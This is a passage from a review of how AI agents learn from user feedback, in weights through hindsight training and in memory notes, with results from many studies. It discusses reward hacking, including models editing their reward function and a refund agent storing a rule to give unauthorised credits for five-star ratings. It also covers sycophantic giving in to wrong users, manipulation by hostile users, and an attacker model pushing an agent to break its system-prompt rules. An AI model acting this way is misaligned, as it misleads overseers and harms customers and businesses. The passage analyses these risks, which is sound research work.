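This probably explains only part of the disagreement. The same GPT-4 judge scored both benchmarks in the 2025 study, and on MT-Bench it usually favoured the models trained with complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models on the feedback, and they too used a language model to decide whether a complaint had been resolved. On the real conversations, its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). SDPO's small, mixed gains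 on unfiltered WildChat data are compatible with both the view that real replies contain a useful signal and the view that most of them add little.

A user's complaint can be valid and still teach a model a bad general lesson. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks may want bacon. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who makes the same request.

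*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides each user reply into parts. If a part corrects a fact or enforces a requested length, it changes the model's default behaviour through a version of SDPO. If it expresses an optional preference, such as for a kitchen analogy, it trains a separate component that decides whether the preference suits a new request. An unrelated request, such as one for a poem, changes neither. The design is sensible, but it still depends on the original model to sort the parts correctly.

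Users' politeness can also make failed attempts look successful. *Learning through Discernment* fine-tuned small models each night on attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. One version of its feedback reader counted polite thanks as success, and three of five training runs collapsed. With a more careful version, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for the first two weeks, but by day 60 they no longer did better than models that judged themselves.

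In a customer-service test where users couldn't see whether the agent had done the task, the reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures where the user had thanked the agent.

### Unreasonable and hostile replies

Some users want things the developer shouldn't give them. Liu and colleagues found that users in one chat log often praised models to encourage them to carry out harmful tasks. At a refund desk, a customer might write, "you should have paid me without checking the date". Hindsight training on that reply could then discourage the date check that the agent had learned from the other customer's complaint.

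Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish a sincere correction from an attempt to manipulate the model, and Wang and colleagues say that OpenClaw-RL needs stronger filtering for the same reason. Fast learning increases the risk of manipulation because, if an update uses only 16 samples, one persistent user of a shared model could supply most of them.

Undoing the damage may also be hard. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) tried to remove one user's corrections from a robot's policy that had learned from several people. When users had only partly corrected the robot's actions, no tested method recovered the policy the robot would have had without that user. The other users had been correcting a robot that already had the removed user's habits, so their corrections reflected those habits too.

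In one test, more training with the remaining users did weaken the removed user's habit. The remaining users all preferred the opposite behaviour, and users took full control when they corrected the robot. A measure of the habit fell from 0.66 to 0.10, and to about zero when the researchers also deleted the removed user's corrections. Honest customers might gradually repair a shop's agent in the same way, but the agent would keep issuing bad refunds in the meantime.

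### Does hindsight teach deference?

SDPO assumes that the model gives better answers after reading the reply. This assumption fails when the user is wrong and the model gives in. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a study of medical and mathematical questions in which models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites Kim and Khashabi's finding that casual objections sway models more than formal critiques, even when the user gives no reason. SDPO's instruction to use the reply as a guide could add to the pressure to give in.

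When a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, the user can at least see the change. After hindsight training, the model may start with the wrong answer the user would have insisted on, and nothing in the conversation would show that it used to answer correctly. The risk is greatest for misconceptions that many users share.

Even correct replies might teach a model to agree too readily. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on examples of confirming users' correct answers to problems about greatest common divisors. The model also learned to confirm wrong answers. This evidence is indirect because the experiment used ordinary examples, not hindsight advantages.

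Kleine Buening and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, barely changed after SDPO (36.6% before and 36.5% after). This is only mildly reassuring, because TruthfulQA doesn't include users who insist on a wrong answer. A more direct test would be to count how often the model agrees with users who state wrong answers, before and after training.

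They also suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback. The shop could include its refund policy and the customer's order record. A complaint that the agent should have checked the date would then be consistent with the policy, while a demand that it issue a refund without checking would conflict with it. The experiments on SDPO, OpenClaw-RL and LOFA did not test whether the model would follow the policy when an angry customer's feedback conflicted with it.

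## Agents with fixed weights that keep notes on their feedback

Hindsight training puts a user's correction into the weights. A developer can instead keep the weights fixed and have the agent write the correction down. Reflexion did this between attempts at the same task, but a customer-service agent needs notes it can find weeks later, when another user has a similar problem.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested a memory store of this kind on a banking agent. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system they tested. They published the outcome of every episode, so readers can check some of their conclusions.

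### One rule after each episode

The tasks come from τ-bench, a public benchmark for agents that deal with customers. A language model plays a bank customer, and the agent can read and change the bank's database. The agent has to find the bank's rules by keyword search in about 700 policy documents. An episode succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. When the experiment ran, the best published success rates were around 25%, and only about 40% when the prompt already contained the relevant documents.

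After the conversation, the agent gets one more turn, in which it learns how it did and writes a note. The feedback is either a verdict, which says only whether the outcome was right, or a verdict plus a correction, which gives the right sequence of actions after a failure. The instructions for the note depend on the case:

- After a success, the agent writes a "verified rule" of the form WHEN this situation, THEN this action. The harness lists the actions that changed the database, so that the agent doesn't credit the success to its polite goodbye.
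- After a failure with only a verdict, it writes a warning of the form WHEN this situation, do NOT take this action. The instructions tell it not to guess the right answer.
- After a failure with a correction, it compares the right actions with its own and writes a verified rule. A program rejects the note if it leaves out a decisive detail, such as the name of an account or an amount.

For the headphone refund, a rule might be "WHEN a customer asks to return an item, THEN look up the purchase date and approve the refund if it falls within 30 days." Each note also includes a question that a future agent might ask during a task, and later searches mainly match against this question. The agent can't save notes during the conversation, when it may be confidently making a mistake.

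The agent has to search for the notes to use them, because the harness never inserts one on its own. The first customer message includes a reminder for the agent to search before responding, search again if the request changes, and follow any verified rule it finds or explain why the rule doesn't apply.

### A verdict or a correction

Tablan and colleagues ran 97 tasks four times in each condition, finishing each round of all the tasks before starting the next. The memory store started empty and filled as the agent worked. They tested Mistral Large, a model that a bank could run on its own computers, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

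| | Solved in round 1 | Solved in round 4 | Success rate over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6 of 97 | 7 of 97 | 6.4% |
| Mistral Large, verdicts | 5 of 97 | 14 of 97 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 9 of 97 | 23 of 97 | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 22 of 97 | 24 of 97 | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 26 of 97 | 48 of 97 | 39.7% |

The overall rates understate the benefit because they include a first round in which the agent had no notes on the current task. By the fourth round, corrections had roughly doubled Sonnet's success rate and more than tripled Mistral's. The gain from verdicts was smaller and less certain, at 3.9 percentage points over all rounds (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 7.2).

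Corrections helped most with tasks that Mistral couldn't solve alone. Without memory, it failed 84 of the tasks in every round. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, and five with verdicts.

A simple calculation shows why a verdict helps so much less than a correction. Suppose a task has ten plausible actions and only one is right. After one correction, the agent knows which one it is. With only verdicts, an agent without memory has a 10% chance of picking the right action on every attempt. An agent that remembers its successes has a 34% chance of finding it within four attempts, and warnings about past failures raise this only to 40%.

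By the fourth round, the store should have contained a verified rule for every task, but Mistral still solved fewer than a quarter of them. It may have missed the rule in its search, or found it and then mishandled another step. Agents that start with the relevant documents also score low, which suggests that carrying out the steps is a large part of the problem.

Lessons from corrections also seemed to last less well than lessons from verdicts. After solving a task in one round, Mistral solved it again in the next round in 23 of 26 cases (88%) with verdicts and 28 of 43 (65%) with corrections. Without memory it did so 61% of the time, so corrections barely improved its consistency on this measure. Sonnet did better, at 83% with corrections and 70% without memory.

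Part of the difference between verdicts and corrections comes from the difficulty of the tasks. An agent that learns only from verdicts has to find the solution itself, so it mostly saves solutions to tasks it can already solve. An agent that receives corrections also gets rules for harder tasks. On the 13 tasks that Mistral had also solved without memory, the published outcomes are 20 of 22 for verdicts and 15 of 20 for corrections. The gap is smaller on these tasks, but the numbers are too small to draw firm conclusions from.

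The notes also helped a different model. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it could read the finished store that Sonnet had built from corrections. With its own corrections, Mistral solved 17.0% of the tasks, but that figure includes the early rounds, so its fourth-round rate of 23.7% is a fairer comparison. More surprisingly, Mistral's notes raised Sonnet's rate from 24.8% to 31.4%, even though Mistral is the weaker model.

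### Did the agent just store the answers?

The agent saw the same 97 tasks four times, and its notes had to include the decisive details word for word, so it could have improved by looking up the answers in its notes.

Tablan and colleagues reject this explanation because the simulated customer behaves differently each time, the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule can help, and the notes also helped a second model. The first two points show that using the notes takes some judgement. The third is weak, because an answer key would also help a second model.

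The first round is better evidence, and it supports the objection. An agent near the end of that round could already search notes from dozens of other tasks. If the notes contained general lessons about banking, first-round success should have been clearly higher with memory than without it. Mistral succeeded on 6 tasks without memory, 9 with memory and corrections, and 5 with memory and verdicts. Sonnet succeeded on 22 without memory and 26 with it. Chance could easily produce all of these differences. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that lessons hardly seemed to carry over between tasks, and suggest that this benchmark's tasks have little in common.

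So the agent learned to handle particular situations when they came up again. That would still be useful at a real bank or refund desk, where many customers have the same few problems. But a developer shouldn't expect the same gains on new kinds of request. A good test would use new tasks that depend on the same policies but have different right answers.

### If the verdicts were wrong

A program issued the verdicts in this experiment by comparing the database with the right answer, and it made no mistakes, unlike real customers and reviewers. Each condition ran only once, with one kind of task, and Sonnet was never tested with verdicts alone.

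Random errors in feedback could do more damage here than in training, where they only weaken the signal, because each note comes from a single episode. Suppose an agent is right 6.4% of the time, as Mistral was, and its feedback comes from the earlier judge, who approves 80% of correct refund decisions and 30% of wrong ones. Over 1,000 episodes, the judge would approve 51 of the 64 correct decisions and 281 of the 936 wrong ones, so about 85% of the "verified" rules would be wrong. For an agent with Sonnet's success rate, 53% would be wrong.

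The store's protections would then preserve the mistakes, because the agent is instructed not to contradict or weaken a verified rule. Waiting for more evidence reduces the errors only slowly. If Mistral's store accepted an action only after three customers had independently approved it in the same situation, about 44% of the accepted actions would still be wrong. Spark ranks notes partly by how useful agents have found them. Tablan and colleagues expect this to help with unreliable feedback, but they did not include that question in their study.

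### Comments from experts

A company can avoid many of these errors by asking people who know the right answer. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes an assistant that answers questions about a company's documents and learns from experts' written comments. In its example, a user asks how to extract the week from a date, and the assistant suggests a function that works in several database systems but not in PostgreSQL, which the company uses. An expert points this out in a comment. When another user asks how to find the difference between two dates, the assistant retrieves the comment and gives an answer for PostgreSQL.

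The assistant writes a search query, retrieves documents, and then writes an answer. Databricks feeds comments relevant to the question into the search step as well as the answer step. If only the answer step used the comment, the assistant might have to write about PostgreSQL from documents about something else.

With 32 comments, the assistant's answers to questions it hadn't seen before met nearly 80% of experts' expectations, up from 11.7%. Completeness also rose by 12 percentage points. Because the questions were new, this is better evidence of general learning than the banking experiment provides. But the team wrote the comments from a prepared list of expectations instead of collecting them from experts at work, and language models then judged the answers against expectations of the same kind. Thirty-two comments can improve many answers when a few preferences, such as the choice of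 database, apply to many questions.

*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) found a similar benefit with an even simpler store, a folder of text files. The agent lists the file names, opens the ones that look relevant, and edits them after it receives feedback. In a sequence of 12 writing tasks of mixed kinds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with feedback and notes, compared with 0.52 without either. The scores cover only the final tasks of each kind. A language model used the same rubric to write the feedback and award the scores, so the agent may mostly have worked out what that rubric rewarded.

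Upwork, the freelance marketplace, tested agents on 322 jobs that its clients had posted and paid for (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *UpBench*). Experienced freelancers divided each job into 5 to 20 requirements. After an agent attempted a job, a freelancer marked each requirement as passed or failed and added comments. If the attempt failed, the agent tried again using this feedback. A job counted as complete only if the agent's work met every requirement that the freelancers had labelled critical or important.

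| | Complete after first attempt | Complete after feedback and second attempt | Retried jobs that then passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

These gains look substantial, but some may come from having a second chance, because Yi and colleagues didn't let the agents retry without feedback. GPT-5 completed 19.6% of all jobs on its first attempt and 19.0% of its retried jobs after feedback. If every job were equally hard, a second attempt without comments would have done just as well. Failed jobs are presumably harder than average, so the comments probably helped, but it's impossible to tell how much from these data. The study also didn't measure how often two freelancers would agree.

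Upwork advertises the result as an increase of up to 70%, which is GPT-5's 14-point gain divided by its low starting rate. It also says that simple jobs like these account for less than 6% of the value of work on its platform. Upwork explains that the measure ignores tone and style, so a job counted as complete may still fall short of what a client expects. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* notes that the reviewers were all among the platform's top-rated freelancers, so less experienced staff might give less useful comments.

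Reviewers spent about 20 minutes on each round of feedback, according to eWeek's *Upwork Says AI Works Best With Humans*. About one retried job in five succeeded, so each extra completed job took roughly 100 minutes of expert time. UpBench used each comment only to improve the job it was about. With a memory store, the same comment could also improve later jobs, but only if it applies to them, as "this client always wants prices without tax" does and "the third column is missing" probably doesn't.

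### Asking first and correcting afterwards

An agent can ask for feedback before it acts, as well as learn from reviewers' comments after a mistake. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of feedback in a system called PAHF. Before acting, the agent searches its notes on the user and asks a question if they leave the task unclear. If it gets the task wrong, the user corrects it. The agent saves what it learns from the user's answers and corrections, either as a new note or by rewriting an existing note on the same subject.

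The researchers simulated the users. In the household tasks, a language model with a list of preferences played a user requesting things from a robot, such as a favourite drink. In the shopping tasks, a language model answered the agent's questions, and a program checked the agent's choice and, if the product was wrong, reported which feature ruled it out. Partway through, the researchers changed the users' preferences. They tested the agents on new requests before and after the change, without giving feedback during the tests.

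| Success rate | Household, original preferences | Household, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, an agent that only asked questions did worse after the user's preferences changed than an agent with no memory. Its notes recorded that the user liked Coke, so it kept bringing Coke without asking. In a simplified model, Liang and colleagues prove that an agent makes at most about one mistake per change of preference if it updates its notes after each correction, but can repeat the same mistake indefinitely if it receives no corrections.

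The shopping results are less clear-cut, because questions alone still worked fairly well after the change, perhaps because each product had several features and the agent kept finding something it didn't know. In both settings, corrections alone came within four percentage points of corrections and questions together. Questions mainly helped by reducing mistakes early on, before the agent had notes to rely on.

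For a refund desk, that could matter more than the final success rate, because a mistake can cost the shop a refund and answering a question takes the customer a few seconds. But the simulated users always answered and always explained what was wrong. Real customers often do neither, so a shop that relied on corrections would probably keep outdated notes for longer than this experiment suggests.

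### Lessons that are too broad

Notes that are correct for one occasion but too broad for the next are a more common problem than outdated preferences. In one of PAHF's examples, the agent learns that Kate likes Coke and brings her one when she is sleepy, but she prefers tea at those times.

Notes often go wrong like this because one episode shows what worked but not where it stops working. "Answer for PostgreSQL" is good advice for database questions but irrelevant to a question about drawing charts. If the agent turned the headphone complaint into the note "check the purchase date before every decision", it might refuse to replace a faulty product still under warranty because the 30 days for returns had passed.

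In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how adding such lessons to an agent's memory affected its performance. Many lessons made the agent better at similar tasks but worse at tasks that only looked similar, and the vaguest lessons did the most damage. Keeping only lessons that helped with the original task didn't solve the problem, and errors built up as the agent added more lessons.

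Their remedy is to treat each lesson as a hypothesis and test it before storing it. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result, and how a program can check this. One example lesson tells the agent to select "round trip" and fill in both dates when a user wants a round-trip flight and has given both. A broader lesson, such as always filling in a return date, would spoil every one-way booking.

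The system then tries out the lesson temporarily, by default on:

- 8 tasks that it should help with
- 16 tasks chosen to expose a lesson that is too broad, such as a one-way booking
- 16 tasks that the agent could already do.

It stores the lesson if the average score on the first group rises by at least 3 points out of 100, no more than 5% of the second group go wrong, and the average loss on the third group is at most 1 point. A lesson that helps but fails in a recognisable set of cases can be narrowed once. Stored lessons that later cause trouble are no longer used.

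In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 helped enough with similar tasks that a system that tested only for improvement would have kept them, but they failed the other tests, going wrong in 22.8% of the cases chosen to expose their flaws. Overall, 3.6% of stored lessons turned out to be harmful, compared with 10.6% when Tang and colleagues left out the tests for overly broad lessons.

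The tests can miss a lesson that fails too often. With 16 cases, a single failure exceeds the 5% limit, but a lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such cases would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time. The tests also require many runs. Running 40 tasks with and without the lesson takes 80 runs, or nearly 300 for each lesson that the system ends up storing.

The method also needs a reliable way to check results. When a language model rather than a program checked them, the completion rate on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, fell from 78.8% to 74.1%. A refund desk could automatically check purchase dates and amounts, but not whether an explanation was clear or an exception was fair.

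The banking agent uses a less demanding method. If it finds a verified rule for a situation that looks the same but calls for a different action, it combines that rule with the new one into a single rule that distinguishes the situations by customer behaviour. It can do this only after it has met both situations, so the first customer with the exception may still get the wrong answer. But the published outcomes show little sign of widespread harm. Of the 40 tasks Sonnet had solved without memory, there were six it never solved with corrections, and it had solved five of those six only once without memory.

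### Reward hacking with fixed weights

Agents can learn to reward hack even when their weights are fixed. Earlier experiments had trained models on a series of tasks with loopholes until some of them edited their own reward function or altered a checklist to look more successful. In 2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge* showed that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could learn to game their instructions without this training, only by reflecting on earlier attempts still in their context. These are old models, and the result doesn't show how often a newer one would do the same.

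The trick in that experiment could disappear with the context, but a memory store can keep it. For example, a refund agent might give an angry customer a £10 credit that shop policy doesn't allow, and the customer gives it five stars. The agent records a success and saves the rule "WHEN a customer is angry, THEN offer a £10 credit." Other agents that share the store find the rule, follow it and get five stars too, which makes the rule look even better. High scores have then selected the behaviour that produces them, even though no one has trained anything.

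The flattering refund agent from the earlier example could develop in the same way. If each new note makes its messages a little warmer and customers' scores keep rising, the agent will keep adding such notes even after they stop helping customers. Testing the notes before storing them wouldn't prevent this if passing depended on customers' scores. Notes about individual users could make the problem worse, since some models have become more likely to agree with a user when given that user's profile.

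Better instructions for the people or models that give the feedback can remove some of the incentive to game it. Gallego describes an earlier method, Specification Self-Correction, in which a model looks for and fixes flaws in a grading rubric that would reward gaming. This helps when the rubric is badly written, but not when customers give high scores for money they aren't owed.

### Having a person approve the notes

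Gallego points out that people can inspect and edit notes kept in plain files. One safeguard would be to hold each new note until someone responsible for the policy approves it, but none of these experiments tested that. In the banking study, software accepted, merged and removed notes without human review.

Approval would take time but could be feasible. The banking agent had to write a note after each of 388 episodes, so a reviewer spending two minutes on each note would need about 13 hours. If automatic tests first rejected as many notes as they did for Tang and colleagues, the reviewer would need about three and a half hours. A business with many notes to review would have to be more selective. It could require approval for notes that affect payments and let the agent save a customer's preference for short replies without approval.

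The reviewer also needs evidence of how the note would work in practice. "WHEN a customer is upset, THEN apologise and offer a credit" sounds reasonable to someone who doesn't know how many customers are upset. Tang and colleagues store each lesson with the tests it went through and their results, which would be a good start. A shop could also search last month's requests for ones that would have triggered the note, and show the reviewer a few where it looks out of place. Without this help, a tired reviewer may approve any well-written note, much as the readers with three minutes per answer accepted convincing arguments for wrong answers.

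Approved notes need an owner and a review date, because policies change. They also need a record of where they came from. Spark creates new notes by generalising from groups of old ones, and PAHF rewrites old notes when it learns something new. If the shop deletes the rule about the £10 credit but not the notes derived from it, the agent may keep giving out credits.

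## The same experience in context, in weights or in both

The systems described so far learned from different tasks and different feedback, so their results can't show whether an agent should keep its experience in notes or in its weights. A fair comparison has to give the same experience to each route. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) made one in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*

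### One stream of tasks, two places to learn

They used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bug reports from xarray, a Python library
- 21 file-management tasks in AppWorld
- 22 measurement tasks in a simulated science laboratory
- 44 faulty queries for one financial database, written in the query language SQL.

The tasks in each environment arrive one at a time, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random orders. The agent makes 16 parallel attempts at each new task, and only these count towards its success rate, which therefore shows how much earlier tasks help with a new one. The agent then learns from these attempts and makes at least one more round of 16 for further experience.

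To provide experience in context, the harness copies whole past attempts into the prompt, including the agent's actions, what it observed and the final feedback. These attempts can take up to 75,776 tokens. The researchers tried four policies, which combined two choices. The harness saved either the best attempt from every round or at most one successful attempt per task. When it ran out of space, it either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones.

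For the weight route, they trained a LoRA adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to its large matrices. A matrix W becomes

W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 32, the size used here, needs only about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The adapter persists from task to task, and a developer can save it, swap it or remove it. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained it either with GRPO, which compares the rewards of the 16 attempts, or with SDPO, which compares token probabilities with and without hindsight.

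The table shows mean success rates. The context rows use the policy with the highest mean, which saved only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full.

| | xarray | AppWorld | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
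| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context alone raised the mean by 20.6 points and GRPO alone by 8.2. The two together gained only about 2 points more than context alone, a difference that could be chance (95% confidence interval roughly −1 to 6 points, paired by task order over five orders). Stronger evidence for combining them is that GRPO raised the mean under all four context policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. It also added 6.4 and 4.3 points in two larger environments, though the researchers tried only one task order there.

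Context probably did so well partly because the tasks were similar. The 22 laboratory tasks are of only two kinds, and the 21 AppWorld tasks come from seven templates with three variants each. An agent that has saved a solution to one variant has a big advantage on the next. Context added only 4.2 points on the database tasks. It may also help a research assistant less than a refund desk, which gets many repeated requests.

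### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

The records of the attempts show that with past attempts in its prompt, the agent searched the xarray code less, almost stopped looking up how AppWorld's apps work, and finished sooner. A developer would hope for this, because the agent doesn't have to rediscover the same facts for every task.

But it also skipped checks that each new task still needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted SQL without running a query first. On the last task in one of the orders, it skipped the query in all 16 attempts, while the untrained agent and the agent trained with GRPO always ran one. A refund agent could make the same mistake. It can learn the 30-day rule from past attempts, but it still has to look up when this customer bought the headphones.

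Adding GRPO to context brought back much of the checking, while lookups stayed rare. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people and request the payments. With context alone, 10 of 16 attempts succeeded. In one failed attempt, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and finished without checking. With GRPO as well, all 16 succeeded. In one of these, the agent requested the correct $29.75 from each roommate and read the requests back before submitting.

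GRPO trains on attempts the model makes with past attempts in its prompt, so it can reinforce new attempts that include a check if those succeed more often. SDPO's teacher is the same model with a successful attempt or the grader's feedback in its prompt, and Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that it may skip these checks.

They also caution that they haven't shown checking caused the gains. In the electricity example, only 7 of the 16 successful attempts inspected the result before finishing, so something else must have improved too. Forcing the agent to check, or preventing it from checking, would test this better.

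All the feedback came from automatic graders, such as software tests, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with noisy human scores. Even these graders made mistakes. One database task asked for two groups of loans without specifying an order, but its grader rejected answers that didn't list a particular group first.

### An adversarial task where training won

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *CLaaS*, short for "continual learning as a service". Their agent, Qwen3-8B, had to follow several rules in its system prompt while another language model tried to make it break one. The attacker had up to three tries per scenario and changed its approach based on the agent's replies. A program checked every reply against the rules.

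The agent worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. Each message got only one reply, as it would in a real conversation, so the researchers couldn't use GRPO, which needs several attempts at the same request. They trained a LoRA adapter with PPO, SDPO, or REINFORCE++, a policy gradient method that doesn't use PPO's second network. A replay buffer kept recent exchanges so that training could use each one many times. The context version added records of earlier attacks to the prompt and didn't change the weights.

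| | Success on later groups | Forgetting | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The first column shows success on groups the agent hadn't yet learned from. Forgetting is the average drop from an agent's best result on a group to its final one. Each figure is an average over nine runs.

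Both studies found that training on rewards helps, but they differ mainly on context, which added 20.6 points in one study and made little difference in the other. The contents of the prompts may explain much of this difference. Mirtaheri and colleagues included complete attempts, usually successful ones, that the agent could imitate. Fallah and colleagues included the attacker's message, the verdict and some feedback, but left out the agent's own replies, so the agent saw many attacks without any examples of good replies. Their limit was also much lower, at 20,000 tokens for the whole prompt.

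The agents also had different things to learn. An agent fixing xarray needs facts about xarray, which a past attempt can supply, while an agent under attack mostly needs a general habit of prioritizing its system prompt. Training seems better suited to teaching that habit, though a short instruction might also have taught it.

SDPO received such an instruction during training. After a failed defence, its teacher prompt included an explanation that the user's message was an attack and that the system instructions took absolute priority. The context version's feedback may have included similar advice, but surrounded by old attacks. Fallah and colleagues didn't test an untrained agent with just that instruction in its prompt, a comparison that would have been informative and easy to run. The advice can't explain the whole result, because PPO and REINFORCE++ learned only from pass or fail and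 still beat the context version by a wide margin.

Letting exchanges stay in the replay buffer for up to 50 updates instead of one raised SDPO's final success from 45.3% to 75.2%. Even the lower figure is well above the context result, so longer replay increased SDPO's lead but wasn't needed for it. Fallah and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and replay settings by hand, while the search ranges they published include no alternatives for the context version.

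These differences may also help explain why SDPO did so badly in the other study. There it had no replay buffer, took only three training steps per task, and often had only the number of tests an attempt had passed to learn from. The CLaaS results are good evidence that an agent can learn a general habit from single attempts, but weaker evidence against keeping experience in context, because the context version lacked the kind of example that worked best elsewhere.

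### Rewriting the prompt

A developer can also use experience to rewrite the agent's standing instructions instead of copying old attempts into the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with reinforcement learning in *GEPA*. Their method, also called GEPA, repeats four steps:

1. It picks an existing prompt and runs the agent with it on a few training examples.
2. A language model reads what the agent did, the scores and any written feedback, and then revises the prompt.
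3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same examples, GEPA tests it on a separate validation set.
4. It keeps the prompts that do best on at least one validation example, and favours those that lead on many examples when it picks the next one to revise.

The fourth step keeps a prompt that solves a few unusual cases even if its average score is mediocre. On four tasks, GEPA improved the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the prompt with the best average.

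With Qwen3-8B, the average score on six tasks was 45.2 before any optimisation, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA used most of its attempts to choose between prompts and learned from only 79 to 737 of them.

GRPO beat GEPA on one of the six tasks, a set of competition mathematics problems, scoring 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. Instructions can specify what a model should look for, but they may not make it much better at mathematics. GRPO's poor results on the other tasks could also be due to the training set-up. On questions that require several documents, it gained only one point from 24,000 attempts, while GEPA gained 20 points.

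Two of the researchers behind GEPA later worked on *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that alternates between improving the prompt with GEPA and training the weights with reinforcement learning. The team writes that optimising the prompt alone usually can't match the gains from updating the weights. On a difficult fact-checking task, the trained weights and the new prompt together scored 21.2%, compared with 11.6% for the weights alone and 10.6% for the prompt alone. In mathematics, success rose from 20.0% to 47.2%, and almost all of the gain came from the weights.

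These results suggest that adding text to the prompt works well when the model lacks only a fact or procedure it needs for the task, and that training helps more when the model has the information but still can't use it reliably.

### Are notes a kind of memory?

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) argue in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that notes, however useful, shouldn't count as learning. An agent with fixed weights starts every session as the same model with more notes. If it fails to retrieve the relevant note, it is no better at the task than it was in its first session.

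They also argue that notes can be an inefficient way to learn how rules combine. Suppose a shop has 20 conditions that can affect a refund, such as a sale price, a gift receipt or a missing part. There are 190 pairs of conditions. The agent always gets a pair right if its store contains an example of that pair, and it gets other pairs right with probability a. If the store covers n of N pairs, its accuracy is at most

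n/N + (1 − n/N) × a.

With a = 0.6, reaching 90% accuracy would take examples of at least 143 pairs. A learner that can discover the underlying rule could need far fewer examples, depending on how complicated the rule is.

The calculation is correct, but its practical importance depends on a. If the agent can work out the rule from a few examples or from a written policy, a may already be 0.9 or higher, in which case the argument no longer applies. The other half of the comparison assumes a learner suited to the rule, which fine-tuning a language model doesn't guarantee. Xu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say they haven't tested their claim on leading models with equal computing power.

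They propose taking the notes away to test what the agent can still do. Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that had learned through both routes. On the xarray tasks, one of these agents succeeded 43.8% of the time with its adapter and past attempts, 32.1% with only the adapter and 23.6% with only the past attempts. Some of what it had learned was therefore in the weights. On AppWorld, however, the adapter alone did worse than the original model. The agents had seen all these tasks before, so the results may include memorised answers.

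For a shop, it may not matter whether notes count as true memory, as long as the agent has them when it needs them. Training may not be possible anyway, because many companies use models whose weights they can't change. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for using notes. It reports that an agent with fixed weights matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, stronger models supplied correct solutions for the agent's notes, so the two methods didn't use the same experience.

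### Comparing the routes property by property

The table compares the two routes and indicates which differences the experiments measured. The inferences come from how the methods work.

| | In context | In weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Next request | After a batch of feedback | Measured |
| Feedback needed | Often less | Often more | Measured with automatic graders |
| Capacity | Limited by the prompt | Takes no prompt space | Context limit measured, weight limit unknown |
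| Running cost | Extra text in each request | Little extra after training | Inferred |
| Forgetting | Loses text it drops or rewrites | Can lose old skills | Measured, with mixed results |
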